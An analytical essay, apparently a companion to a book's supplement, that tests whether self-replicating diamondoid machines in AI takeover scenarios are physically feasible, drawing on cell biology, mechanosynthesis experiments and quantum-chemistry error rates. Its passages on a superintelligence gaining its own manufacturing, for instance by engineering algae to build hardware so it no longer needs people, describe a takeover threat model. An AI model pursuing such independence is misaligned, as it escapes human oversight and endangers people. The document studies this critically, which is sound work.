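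A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, and ribosomes in more complex cells, such as ours, add about 2. BioNumbers' *Peptide chain elongation rate*, an entry in a Harvard database, gives 12 to 21 a second for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Drexler's arm would perform a million operations a second, about 50,000 times the bacterial rate.

Alberts and colleagues put the error rate at about one wrong amino acid in 10,000. Other sources suggest it is often higher. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* (2025) gives a range of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 for *E. coli*. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* (2026) gives an average of one in 1,000, and cites a model in which 20 to 23 percent of new proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid. That percentage is consistent with the average, since at one error in 1,000, a chain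 of 250 amino acids has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one.

Drexler's simplest assembler could tolerate only one error in 10⁸, so the ribosome's error rate is at least 10,000 times too high for it. Cells tolerate these errors because many wrong amino acids do little harm, and because cells keep many copies of most proteins and break down the faulty ones to reuse their parts. A machine can therefore copy itself without Drexler's accuracy if its parts are easy to make and it can replace them.

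### How fast cells copy themselves

*E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, according to *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024). Copying its DNA takes about 40 minutes, so the cell starts the next copy before it has finished the last. The marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* has the shortest known doubling time, under 10 minutes.

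These records depend on ample nutrients. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* (2024) notes that the 9.8-minute figure comes from a complex medium, a broth rich in ready-made nutrients, and that researchers have seen such rates only for short periods.

Ribosomes also limit how fast a cell can replicate. The proteins in a bacterial ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, so one ribosome adding 20 amino acids a second needs a little over six minutes to make the protein parts of another. If ribosomes made only more ribosomes, and each new one joined in, their number would double in a bit more than four minutes. *Vibrio* takes only about twice that long to double while also making everything else it needs. A faster replicator would need a faster ribosome or a different way to build its parts.

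Algae grow more slowly but live on light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals instead of a broth. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours. *Distinctions in photochemistry between Chlorella ohadii and Chlorella sorokiniana* (2026) reports a doubling time of 1.8 hours for one green alga under extreme light and plentiful carbon dioxide. *Toward Sustainability* (2026), a review of light-driven microbes in industry, gives 1.9 hours for the fastest strain of cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) it covers. That strain grew at 41°C in 3 percent carbon dioxide, about 70 times the share in ordinary air. The most widely used laboratory strain takes 5 to 6 hours even with extra carbon dioxide.

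Biology proves that machinery made of soft molecules can copy itself in water, using nutrients from its surroundings, in ten minutes to a day. Algae come closest to Yudkowsky's machines that run on sunlight and air, but they still need liquid water and minerals such as phosphorus and iron, which air does not supply. No known organism runs its molecular machinery without water or builds with diamond.

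### Why evolution might have missed better machines

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells are nowhere near the best possible machines, because natural selection is a poor way to search for designs.

It is slow, for a start. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent reproductive advantage, which is large, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. The first figure comes from the formula 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population and s is the advantage, and the second is 2s. (For a population of a million the formula gives about 920 generations. The supplement prints 2,763, which is the answer for a 1 percent advantage.)

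Natural selection also cannot plan. Each new design is an altered copy of an old one, and every step has to be useful or at least harmless by itself. In fish, a nerve runs straight from the brain to the gills. Giraffes inherited the same layout, so the nerve runs down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up to the throat, a detour of about fifteen feet. Changes that help only in combination are even harder to evolve. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

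Yudkowsky and Soares point out that freely rotating wheels are known to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. Two drive the tails that microbes swim with, and the third is part of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of the work in cells. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. A manipulator arm that places atoms would have the same problem, because a partly formed arm would be useless.

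They explain the weakness of proteins in a similar way. Changing one amino acid often leaves most of a loosely held fold intact and alters the protein's function only a little, so mutations can improve it gradually. A change to a rigid framework of covalent bonds would more often ruin it. On this view, weak bonds made proteins easy to evolve, and an engineer doesn't have to use them.

This is a good explanation of why evolution would have missed diamondoid machines if they can work, but it isn't a separate reason to believe they can work. As evidence that they can, Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing engineering. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed of the fastest, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons fire.

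These comparisons leave out self-replication. Aircraft come from factories, which depend on mines, power stations and millions of workers. The smallest artificial system that makes all its own parts is something like the world economy, which takes more than twenty years to double. An alga that doubles in 15 hours is more than 10,000 times faster. Engineers have beaten animals at flying and calculating, but they have not come close to matching living things at self-replication, the ability that matters most to the AI scenarios.

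### Freitas's artificial red blood cell

The supplement's worked example is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in the mid-1990s. It has never been built. *Respirocytes* (Freitas 2002) describes a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide, containing 18 billion precisely arranged atoms. Diamondoid tanks inside would hold oxygen, carbon dioxide and ballast water. Sorting wheels of the kind Drexler proposed would pump the gases in and out, powered by glucose from the blood and controlled by a small computer.

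Freitas calculated that tanks of flawless diamond or sapphire could work at about 100,000 atmospheres. He chose 1,000, which leaves a hundredfold safety margin. The design would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as natural red cells.

His own numbers can be used to check the published ratio of 236. A full respirocyte holds 1.51 billion oxygen molecules in about half a cubic micrometre, or 2.9 billion per cubic micrometre. A red cell stores oxygen as densely as a gas at 0.51 atmospheres, or about 12 million molecules per cubic micrometre. The respirocyte therefore stores about 240 times as much oxygen in the same volume. But the body can use only about a quarter of the oxygen in a red cell, while a respirocyte would release all of its oxygen. It would therefore deliver over 900 times as much to the tissues, so the published 236 looks like a comparison of storage and is a conservative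 estimate.

A dose of about 5.6 cubic centimetres, half respirocytes and half water, would match the working capacity of all the red cells in the body. Freitas calculated that a one-litre dose would let a person at rest hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from storing gas under pressure, which is ordinary engineering. Steel diving cylinders already hold air at around 200 atmospheres. The pumps, sensors, fuel cells, computers and other parts that make the tank useful are more doubtful, because each has to work for years in blood. Freitas included at least ten of each part in case some failed. He wrote in 2001 that such machines might become possible in 10 to 30 years, and 25 years later nobody has built one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might fail, and argue only that some design could carry oxygen hundreds of times better than blood does.

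They are probably right about that, but a respirocyte, like a human red cell, does not copy itself. Bone marrow makes red cells. Replacing one person's red cells would take 5.36 trillion respirocytes, and the design assumes that a factory able to make them already exists.

### Why cells may be hard to beat

Jones's preference for soft machines makes more sense in light of how things move inside a cell. Heat constantly knocks molecules about, and cells rely on this random motion over short distances and on motor proteins over long ones. A typical protein wanders across a bacterium one micrometre wide in about a twentieth of a second, and the cell spends no energy on the trip. Kinesin, a motor protein that carries cargo along fibres, takes up to 200 steps of 8 nanometres a second, so it would need more than half a second to cover the same micrometre and would use about 125 molecules of ATP.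 Along a nerve a metre long, however, kinesin takes about a week, while random motion would take more than a thousand years.

Stickiness also helps cells. Some parts of a protein chain avoid water, which makes the chain fold, and finished proteins then join together on their own. Enzymes hold molecules by weak attractions, so they can release them afterwards. Cells can also break a damaged protein down into amino acids and reuse them, which is much harder to do with a broken piece of diamond.

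There is some evidence that evolution has tuned these machines well. In the 1960s, researchers found mutant ribosomes that make fewer errors than normal ones. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* notes that these mutants work more slowly and that the bacteria carrying them grow more slowly. The paper's own experiments found a mutant that is faster but makes more mistakes. This suggests that the normal ribosome is near the best balance between speed and accuracy, at least among designs a few mutations away. We can infer little from this about other machines.

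The most sweeping version of the sceptical case is "Grey goo is unlikely", an April 2023 essay by the blogger bhauth. (Grey goo is an old name for self-copying machines that consume everything around them.) bhauth goes through the ways a tiny machine could differ from a cell, and argues that each is impossible, useless or already present in some organism.

A self-replicating machine made mostly of metal would have trouble finding enough of it. Iron is common, yet a shortage of it often limits the growth of algae, which need only traces. Metal also oxidizes in air or water, so a machine that added metal atoms one by one would end up with a lump of oxide. These are good arguments against metal replicators, but they don't apply to diamondoid, which is mostly carbon. A carbon machine might still need metals for some of its chemistry.

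Many 3D printers melt their material, but bhauth argues that very small objects lose heat too fast for that. A rough calculation supports this. Keeping a spot 100 nanometres wide 1,000 degrees hotter than the surrounding water would take about 0.4 milliwatts, hundreds of millions of times the power a whole bacterium uses. Heating the entire machine wouldn't work either, because the flexible organic molecules that control reactions in cells fall apart well below 200°C. But Drexler's machines would work at ordinary temperatures, using force and reactive molecules instead of heat, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

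**Energy.** Ordinary electric motors depend on magnets and work better when they are large. Electrostatic motors work better at small scales, but they need insulation and switches that are hard to make inside a cell. bhauth suggests using charged atoms to turn one molecule against another, which is how some natural motors work. Molecular motors also use fuel on every step, so an arm that moves everything deliberately would use energy for motion that cells get without using fuel. A mechanical replicator would therefore be less efficient, but it could still work if it had energy to spare.

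bhauth argues that the parts of a machine with no liquid inside would clump together. A vacuum would be worse, in bhauth's view, because gas would leak in whenever the machine took in raw material, and pumping it out would take too much energy. Clumping is a serious problem for loose parts, but less so for gears and rods that bearings hold in place. Drexler's sorting wheels are meant to solve the leak problem. bhauth gives no figures for the energy needed for pumping, and one reader replied that power can cross a wall mechanically or as electricity, so fuel molecules don't need to enter.

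An enzyme could not make or handle the molecules that add carbon to diamond at room temperature, because they are reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. bhauth also asks how a machine with a diamond shell could divide, since nothing removes carbon from diamond at low temperature. A machine could avoid the second problem by building its copy outside its shell. The first problem is harder to avoid. It means the chemistry needs a separate, dry place, which the earlier, protein-based machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to build.

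**Positioning arms.** bhauth thinks a rigid arm is pointless if its tip has to be an enzyme, because enzymes need to flex to work, and a flexible tip shakes too much at room temperature to place anything accurately. If the tip also needs a cell's chemistry to supply it, the arm is an addition to an ordinary living cell, useful only for making more arms. This agrees with calculations of stiffness, which show that protein arms miss their target far too often. The argument does not cover the stiff molecular tools that chemists have simulated for placing carbon on diamond, which are very different from enzymes.

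The essay is therefore strongest against hybrids, in which soft and stiff parts share the same watery space, and weakest against a finished Drexler factory. Its arguments rest on a general rule that any basic improvement a cell could use has probably already evolved. The giraffe's nerve is a reason to doubt this rule. Even bhauth allows exceptions, having designed a chemical pathway for capturing carbon dioxide that is meant to be more efficient than the natural ones.

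### The dispute over covalent bonds

For years Yudkowsky explained the weakness of flesh by saying that proteins are "held together by van der Waals forces rather than covalent bonds". (Van der Waals forces are very weak attractions between any atoms that come close, and he compared them to static cling.) In December 2023 titotal, a physicist, objected that this is false. Covalent bonds link the protein chain itself and make up roughly 90 percent of the bonds in one common type of fold. Many proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the chain. The folds are held together mostly by hydrogen bonds, which are weaker than covalent bonds but several times stronger than van der Waals forces.

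Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He said flesh tears at its weak bonds, however many strong ones it contains. He agreed that this does not explain bone, whose individual bonds are about as strong as diamond's, and attributed bone's weakness to faults between its crystals. He also withdrew a remark that biology "sticks to" weak and ionic bonds, because wood contains lignin, a densely cross-linked covalent material.

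An organic chemist who checked titotal's post found fault with both arguments. Counting bonds is a poor guide to strength, but weak bonds side by side can add up to more than one strong bond, so the sticky-tape comparison works only when there is very little tape. For example, if you try to pull a long enough strand out of a Kevlar fibre, the strand snaps before it slides free.

Others in the discussion pointed out that hardness differs from toughness, which is resistance to cracking. On the usual toughness scale, bone scores 2 to 4, and higher where growing cracks get deflected. Ordinary natural diamond scores about 2, while specially structured synthetic diamond reaches about 27. A physicist estimated that the best composite of diamond and graphene would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said he had not expected diamond to be so brittle, and that this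 affected which comparisons he thought were fair.

titotal was right about the wording, and Yudkowsky was right that weak forces decide whether a protein keeps its shape. How far engineers could surpass biology depends on the property in question. The possible gain in toughness is modest, but the gain in stiffness, which a positioning arm needs, is a few hundredfold.

### From algae to diamond

Yudkowsky and Soares use bone and wood, which proteins help to build, to argue that soft machines can make hard products. The examples support this, but in neither material does a machine place each piece where a plan requires it. In wood, enzymes make the building blocks of lignin, which then link up largely at random. In bone, proteins guide where mineral crystals grow. Yudkowsky has also called ribosomes "general assemblers" because they can give rise to most other products of biology, while titotal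 objects that they only join amino acids. The ribosome does place each piece according to a plan, but it makes only one kind of bond, in a flexible chain. Nature has no example of a machine that builds a stiff solid by choosing where every bond goes.

Biology supports some versions of the AI scenario much better than others. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would need its own manufacturing before it could do without people, and that it might get this by altering algae to build computing hardware. This relies less on unknown physics than diamondoid machines do, since algae already copy themselves using light and carbon dioxide. But no organism makes anything like a computer chip, so an AI would have to invent a way to do it.

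Diamondoid machines would not need to copy themselves faster than cells. The rate that Yudkowsky and Soares take from *Nanosystems*, one doubling an hour, is slower than *E. coli* in a good broth, though much faster than algae. One reader of bhauth's essay suggested that an engineer would use living cells to gather material and multiply, and dry machines to make the things that cells cannot. That would avoid most of bhauth's objections about efficiency, but someone would still have to build the first dry machine.

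## What has been built so far?

The closest thing anyone has to a first dry machine is the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An STM brings a very sharp needle to within about a nanometre of a surface and puts a small voltage across the gap. Electrons leak across, and the current drops roughly tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre that the gap widens. A computer can therefore map individual atoms by tracking the current as the needle sweeps back and forth. If the needle comes closer, it can drag an atom along the surface.

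In 1990, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". According to Europhysics News, this took 22 hours at a keyboard, or about 38 minutes an atom. The xenon sat on a nickel crystal at very low temperature, according to Chemistry World. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so only a weak attraction held each atom to the metal, and no chemical bond formed or broke.

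Making bonds came later, in 1999, when Wilson Ho's group picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with the needle and joined it to an iron atom. In 2000 a German group led by Karl-Heinz Rieder and Gerhard Meyer cut the iodine atoms off two ring-shaped carbon molecules, pulled the rings together and joined them. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator's notes of an interview with a Nottingham physicist, gives these as notable exceptions in a field where researchers had mostly slid atoms around. Both experiments relied partly on electric current.

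An atomic force microscope measures the force between its tip and the surface, so it doesn't need a current. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed such a tip gently against a chosen silicon atom until the atom came out, leaving its neighbours in place. They also put a single atom into a gap they had made. They applied no voltage, so this was mechanosynthesis in the plain sense, though with silicon.

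Even so, Moriarty said in a 2005 debate that there had not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment, because nobody had even pulled a hydrogen atom off diamond. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes the remark. His standard was harsh given what the Japanese group had done, but reasonable for Drexler's plan, which depends on carbon.

### The attempt on diamond

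Moriarty had argued at length with supporters of Drexler's ideas, and his correspondence with Freitas led him to join a collaboration that Freitas and Merkle had started to build a working nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle had designed molecular tools on computers, including a small diamond-like cage meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. Moriarty's team was the only experimental one. A British research council gave him £1.53 million over five years, and work began in October 2008.

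The diamond work lasted about ten months and produced a few blurred images. Moriarty later gave two reasons for the limited results. First, the tip of an atomic force microscope often loses its shape. On silicon, an operator can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Second, good diamond surfaces were hard to prepare, while silicon only has to be heated to about 1,200°C with an electric current and cools into wide, flat terraces.

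The team never got far enough to try the carbon reaction, so the project didn't show that it fails. They were stopped by routine problems the computer designs had not covered, namely seeing the surface and keeping a tip in working order.

Moriarty's group did better after switching to silicon. On one common silicon surface, the top atoms pair up, and each pair tilts like a seesaw. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of the group's work, describes how the microscope tip could tilt a chosen pair the other way by force alone, at about 5 kelvin. In hundreds of attempts on the undisturbed surface, a neighbouring pair always flipped too. The group also tried and failed to put a hydrogen atom back on a bare silicon atom. Two other groups succeeded in 2017, and one of them called the method "atomic white-out" because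 it can undo a mistake.

By 2014 nobody had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom with every atom's path under control. Moriarty told GiveWell that, optimistically, a microscope might build small ones in about 30 years. He attributed much of the difficulty to the microscope's tip. Operators usually repair a tip by pushing it into the surface, which rearranges its end at random, so they seldom know which atoms are there. The tip changes again when it releases an atom.

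In 2008, a group in Japan found a way round this. Their tip could swap a silicon atom for a tin atom in the surface, and each swap restored the tip. They wrote patterns this way, but Alonso Perez and colleagues call the pairing of tin and silicon "bespoke", a lucky combination that does not carry over to other materials.

Their own latest experiments load a tip with copper and press atoms off it one at a time. They once laid down five single atoms in a row, but say that this was the exception and that clumps usually follow. They did build a compact triangle of three copper atoms, a shape they could not make by pushing atoms together sideways. They have tentative evidence of a fourth atom sitting out of the plane. With ordinary tips, then, the state of the art in three-dimensional building is a possible cluster of four atoms. (Other groups release single copper atoms much more consistently,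 over hundreds of attempts.)

### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, found a way to avoid the tip problem. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the method in December 2025 in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund CBN Nano Technologies, which says it aims to sell atomically precise three-dimensional manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

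An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) scans a flat surface with a sharp tip. CBN Nano instead made the tip flat and put the sharp points on the surface. Its engineers etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200°C for five minutes. The silicon atoms at the top rearrange into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, which serves as the workpiece, or build site. The sharp points are tall molecules that the team scatters on the silicon surface facing the terrace.

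When the flat tip passes over one of these molecules, the current flows through the molecule and the microscope records an image of the tip. Each molecule therefore acts as a needle, and the operators can change needles by moving the tip over another molecule. Because the molecules are identical and the terrace is a clean crystal, the operators know which atoms are on both sides of the gap. Some molecules land upside down and give poor images, so the operators skip them.

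The molecules are also the tools that do the chemistry. Each has about 50 atoms. Its body is a cage of ten atoms, shaped like the smallest repeating piece of diamond, with germanium in place of one carbon. Three flexible legs bond to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms extend in a line from the germanium on top, and an iodine atom caps and protects them. When the operators raise the voltage to around 4 volts, the iodine comes off and leaves a carbon atom with an unused bond, which makes it extremely reactive.

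Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon tip. They lined up the bare carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero, and moved the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each. At 4.4 kelvin, the hydrogen came off in 27 of 28 trials.

Their calculations show that narrowing the gap causes the reaction. When the gap is wide, the hydrogen has to cross a barrier of about 0.19 attojoules, some 3,000 times kT at this temperature, so heat would never carry it over. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks to nothing, and the hydrogen moves across because it binds to carbon more strongly than to silicon, by about 0.32 attojoules. This difference is more than twice what the sticky-fingers rule requires for one failure in 10¹⁵ at room temperature, so the experiment's one failure in 28 attempts probably had some other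 cause, such as poor alignment or a damaged tool.

### Placing two carbon atoms

Five months later the company reported building with carbon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the transfer of one two-carbon unit at 4 kelvin. It goes like this:

1. The operators image the build site with an intact molecule. Hydrogen covers the silicon there, so almost every bond is in use.
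2. A voltage pulse knocks off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a narrow trough in the surface. This leaves two silicon atoms with an unused bond each.
3. The operators move the molecule away from the site, so that the iodine will not land on it, and raise the voltage to remove the cap.
4. They line up the bare end of the molecule with the middle of the trough, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
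5. They bring the two sides together and pull them apart, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, and take an image after each try. At a certain depth the end carbon bonds to one of the two silicon atoms.
6. Pulling back stretches the chain that now joins the tip to the molecule. The bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and both carbon atoms stay on the tip.
7. The loose end of the pair swings across the trough and bonds to the other silicon atom.
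8. The operators move to a fresh molecule and image the site again.

The microscope shows only the start and the end, so the account of steps 5 to 7 comes from simulation. The company identifies the product by matching its image to a simulated one and ruling out known defects. Further support comes from a different route to the same carbon pair. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), another CBN Nano paper, describes how electrons from the microscope can strip small gas molecules on silicon down to that pair. The gas molecules land at random in that method, so nobody chooses where the carbon goes.

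Cowie and colleagues then repeated the transfer to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. The individual pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

The team also bonded new carbon to carbon already on the surface. When the operators aim another molecule at a pair of carbon atoms already there, the new pair attaches to the old one, and the four atoms settle into a chain across the trough. Nobody had reported this structure before. The chain matters more than the X because building upwards means bonding new material to what is already there. The team made two such chains side by side in four transfers, and repeated each transfer many times to see how often it worked.

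| Step | Successes | Yield | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplied together, the four yields give about a 70 percent chance of building both chains without a fault. These figures cover only attempts that began from the correct structure. They leave out time spent finding a good molecule and any faults in preparing the site.

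Of the 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of them, the tool removed a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon, perhaps because the molecule bent sideways. Another 11 left unexplained features, each seen only once. The fourth step was the worst, and the only one in which the same wrong carbon structure recurred. The company suspects that the new carbon was bonding to the neighbouring chain. If so, crowding caused the problem and will get worse in a solid part, where every new atom has close neighbours.

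### Bare silicon and a better tool

In June 2026 the company described results on silicon without the hydrogen coating, where every surface atom can react and the carbon can bond in many places. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the same molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. Often it tore out a silicon atom instead. The carbon that did stay could settle in any of three positions. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could plan a sequence of only about five steps.

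Most of the improvement from 54 to 93 percent came from preparing the site, since the tool was the same. On the hydrogen-coated surface, the tool pulled out a silicon atom perhaps once in 351 attempts.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the two carbon atoms at the top about 5 percent more strongly, and they shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At 77 kelvin, the team removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L-shaped hole. When one step left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they used the same method to pick it up. They call this a preliminary form of error correction.

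This is the best result so far, and it shows that chemists can fix a fault by redesigning the molecule. But it covers only the removal of atoms, and 163 successes are too few to establish a very low error rate. If the true failure rate were one in 54, 163 successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time.

The company published its papers in quick succession, but the work behind them took much longer. Merkle, Freitas and others held a patent on the method by 2023. The company treats the data behind the June and July papers as its intellectual property, so outsiders must rely on the totals and images it chose to publish.

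### What nobody has built

Nearly all of this work took place at about 4 kelvin, and the cold helps. At a given stiffness, a tool's wobble is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is about a ninth of its room-temperature size. A tool with a stiffness of only 0.13 N/m would hold as still at 4 kelvin as a 10 N/m arm does at 300 kelvin. Stray gas also freezes onto the cold walls around the microscope, which keeps the site clean. The 77-kelvin result is more encouraging, because the wobble there is already half its room-temperature size. But nobody has shown the carbon steps at 77 kelvin, let alone at room temperature, where a molecule standing on flexible legs might miss much more often.

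Each molecule also works only once. After it releases its carbon, the operators move on to a fresh one, so chemists have to make a tool of about 50 atoms for every two atoms placed. This hardly matters for a small part, because a patch of surface a hundredth of a millimetre wide would hold over 10,000 usable molecules if each square 200 nanometres on a side held five. But a factory that copies itself could not work this way, because it would need a supply of ready-made tools far heavier than its products. Drexler's design recharges its tools, but CBN Nano has yet to show a carbon tool that can be recharged and reused.

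The products are also far from diamondoid. Each carbon atom in CBN Nano's chains bonds to two neighbours, instead of four as in diamond. The company has placed carbon at chosen positions and bonded carbon to carbon, but it has not yet closed a ring or made a diamond-like cage this way. Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make a part that turns, slides or grips anything.

Moriarty's team had hoped to put a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. CBN Nano has put pairs on silicon. Its tool, like the earlier computer designs, uses germanium in a diamond-like cage so that the carbon will detach. This is progress on a step that everyone had failed to achieve for two decades.

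### How errors add up

If each step fails with probability ε, the chance that n steps all succeed is

(1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε) when ε is small.

At today's yield of 93 percent per step, 100 steps would all succeed about one time in 1,400. Placing the 3,500 atoms of Drexler's planetary gear two at a time would take 1,750 steps, and about 120 of them would fail.

| Errors per step | Chance of a gear with no fault |
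|---|---|
| 7 in 100 (today's carbon steps) | about 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 40 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% |

A 50% chance of building a perfect gear therefore requires an error rate of about one in 2,500, about 180 times lower than today's. Showing that a step is this reliable would take around 7,500 attempts without a failure, and CBN Nano's largest count for any one carbon step is 197. The table's standard is slightly too strict, because some faults in a gear would do no harm, but a misplaced atom on a tooth or a bearing surface probably would.

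If the operators check the site after every step, as CBN Nano already does, and can undo any fault they find, a failed step only adds time. At a 93 percent yield, 1,750 good placements would take about 1,880 tries, plus the repairs. The error rate that matters is then the share of steps that leave a fault the operators miss or cannot undo. With today's 7 percent failure rate, getting that down to one in 2,500 would mean catching and undoing 99.4 percent of faults.

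Existing methods can repair some kinds of damage. The 2017 technique puts back a missing hydrogen atom, which was the problem in nine of the 24 failed carbon steps. If that repair always worked, the failure rate would fall from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. An operator can also pick up stray atoms, like the extra silicon atom. Removing a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place would be harder, because the silicon beneath it may come up too. The 11 unexplained features are harder still to repair, since an operator can't plan a repair without knowing what is there.

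Another way to handle errors is to throw away bad blocks instead of repairing them. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a block that takes ten steps comes out perfect about 48 percent of the time. A builder who kept only the good blocks would need about 3,600 steps to make the 175 blocks for a gear, roughly twice the minimum. But the builder would then have to detach the blocks and join them, and nobody has shown either operation.

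Checking each step with a microscope image usually takes minutes. That might be good enough for building a first gear, but it would be far too slow for Drexler's factory, which would need either reactions that almost never fail or a fast mechanical test that each arm could do on its own.

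## Can AI design it by calculation?

A factory that cannot stop to check every step with a microscope needs reactions that almost never go wrong. Chemists can search for these reactions in the laboratory or on a computer. The fastest AI scenarios depend on searching by computer, because faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster.

### Why reactions are hard to simulate

Electrons hold atoms together, and physicists have known the equation that governs them, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, but it is hard to solve. Because electrons repel each other, a full description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. On a very coarse grid, with ten points along each of the three directions of space, one electron needs 10³ numbers, two need 10⁶, and the ten electrons in a water molecule need 10³⁰. Chemists have much better ways to store this information than a grid,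 but the computation needed for an exact solution still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

The most trusted practical method is coupled cluster, which includes the most important ways electrons avoid each other and ignores the rest. Its computing time grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long.

Density functional theory (DFT) takes much less computing time, and CBN Nano relies on it for its calculations. It works with the density of electrons, which has one value at each point in space however many electrons there are. Computing time grows as about the third power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes only about eight times as long. DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional, which covers the quantum effects that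 make electrons avoid each other. Chemists choose from hundreds of approximate formulas. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls the functional DFT's "principal uncontrolled approximation". With the better traditional formulas, known as hybrids, computing time grows as the fourth power or more.

CBN Nano's carbon-placing tool has about 185 electrons once it has lost its iodine cap. Calculating its energy takes about 6,000 times as much computation as for water under the third-power rule, and about 700 million times as much under the seventh-power rule. Shortcuts that treat distant electrons approximately can greatly reduce the second figure, but a realistic model also has to include some of the silicon on both sides of the gap.

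Simulating motion adds to the computing required. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond). If a machine holds two molecules together for a tenth of a microsecond, simulating that contact takes 100 million steps. At one second of computing per step, simulating one reaction would take about three years.

Chemists usually avoid this by looking for the transition state, the highest point on the easiest path from the starting materials to the product. Its height is the reaction barrier, which they use to calculate the reaction rate.

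### How small errors become large ones

The rate of a reaction is roughly

rate = A·e^(−E/kT),

where E is the barrier and A is how often the molecules try to cross it. If a calculation gets the barrier wrong by an amount δ, it gets the rate wrong by a factor of e^(δ/kT). Chemists often measure these energies in electronvolts (eV), and one electronvolt is 0.16 attojoules. At 300 kelvin, kT is 0.026 eV, so an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted rate about 48-fold.

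Errors of this size are normal. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several functionals, including Skala, which they had trained with machine learning, on a standard set of 76 reaction barriers. The last column below shows how far off the rate would be if the barrier were wrong by the average amount.

| Functional | Growth in cost | Average barrier error | Error in the rate at 300 K |
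|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE, a simple functional | third power | 0.34 eV | about 500,000-fold |
| B3LYP, a popular hybrid | fourth power | 0.22 eV | about 5,000-fold |
| Skala | third power | 0.08 eV | about 19-fold |
| M06-2X, a hybrid that does well on barriers | fourth power | 0.05 eV | about 8-fold |

These are averages for small molecules, so some individual reactions are much further out.

How much this matters depends on how much margin the designer leaves. Suppose a machine, like Drexler's simplest assembler, gives each pair of molecules a million chances to react and can tolerate one error in 10⁸ steps. At room temperature, the intended reaction is reliable enough if its barrier is below about 0.28 eV, and an unwanted reaction is rare enough if its barrier is above about 0.83 eV.

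A designer can tolerate errors in calculated barriers by choosing reactions with wide margins. A reaction with a calculated barrier of 0.25 eV is predicted to almost never fail, but if the true barrier is 0.35 eV, it fails about one time in four. If the designer instead picks a reaction with a calculated barrier of 0.1 eV, whose unwanted alternatives all have barriers above 1 eV, every calculated barrier can be off by 0.15 eV and the machine will still be reliable.

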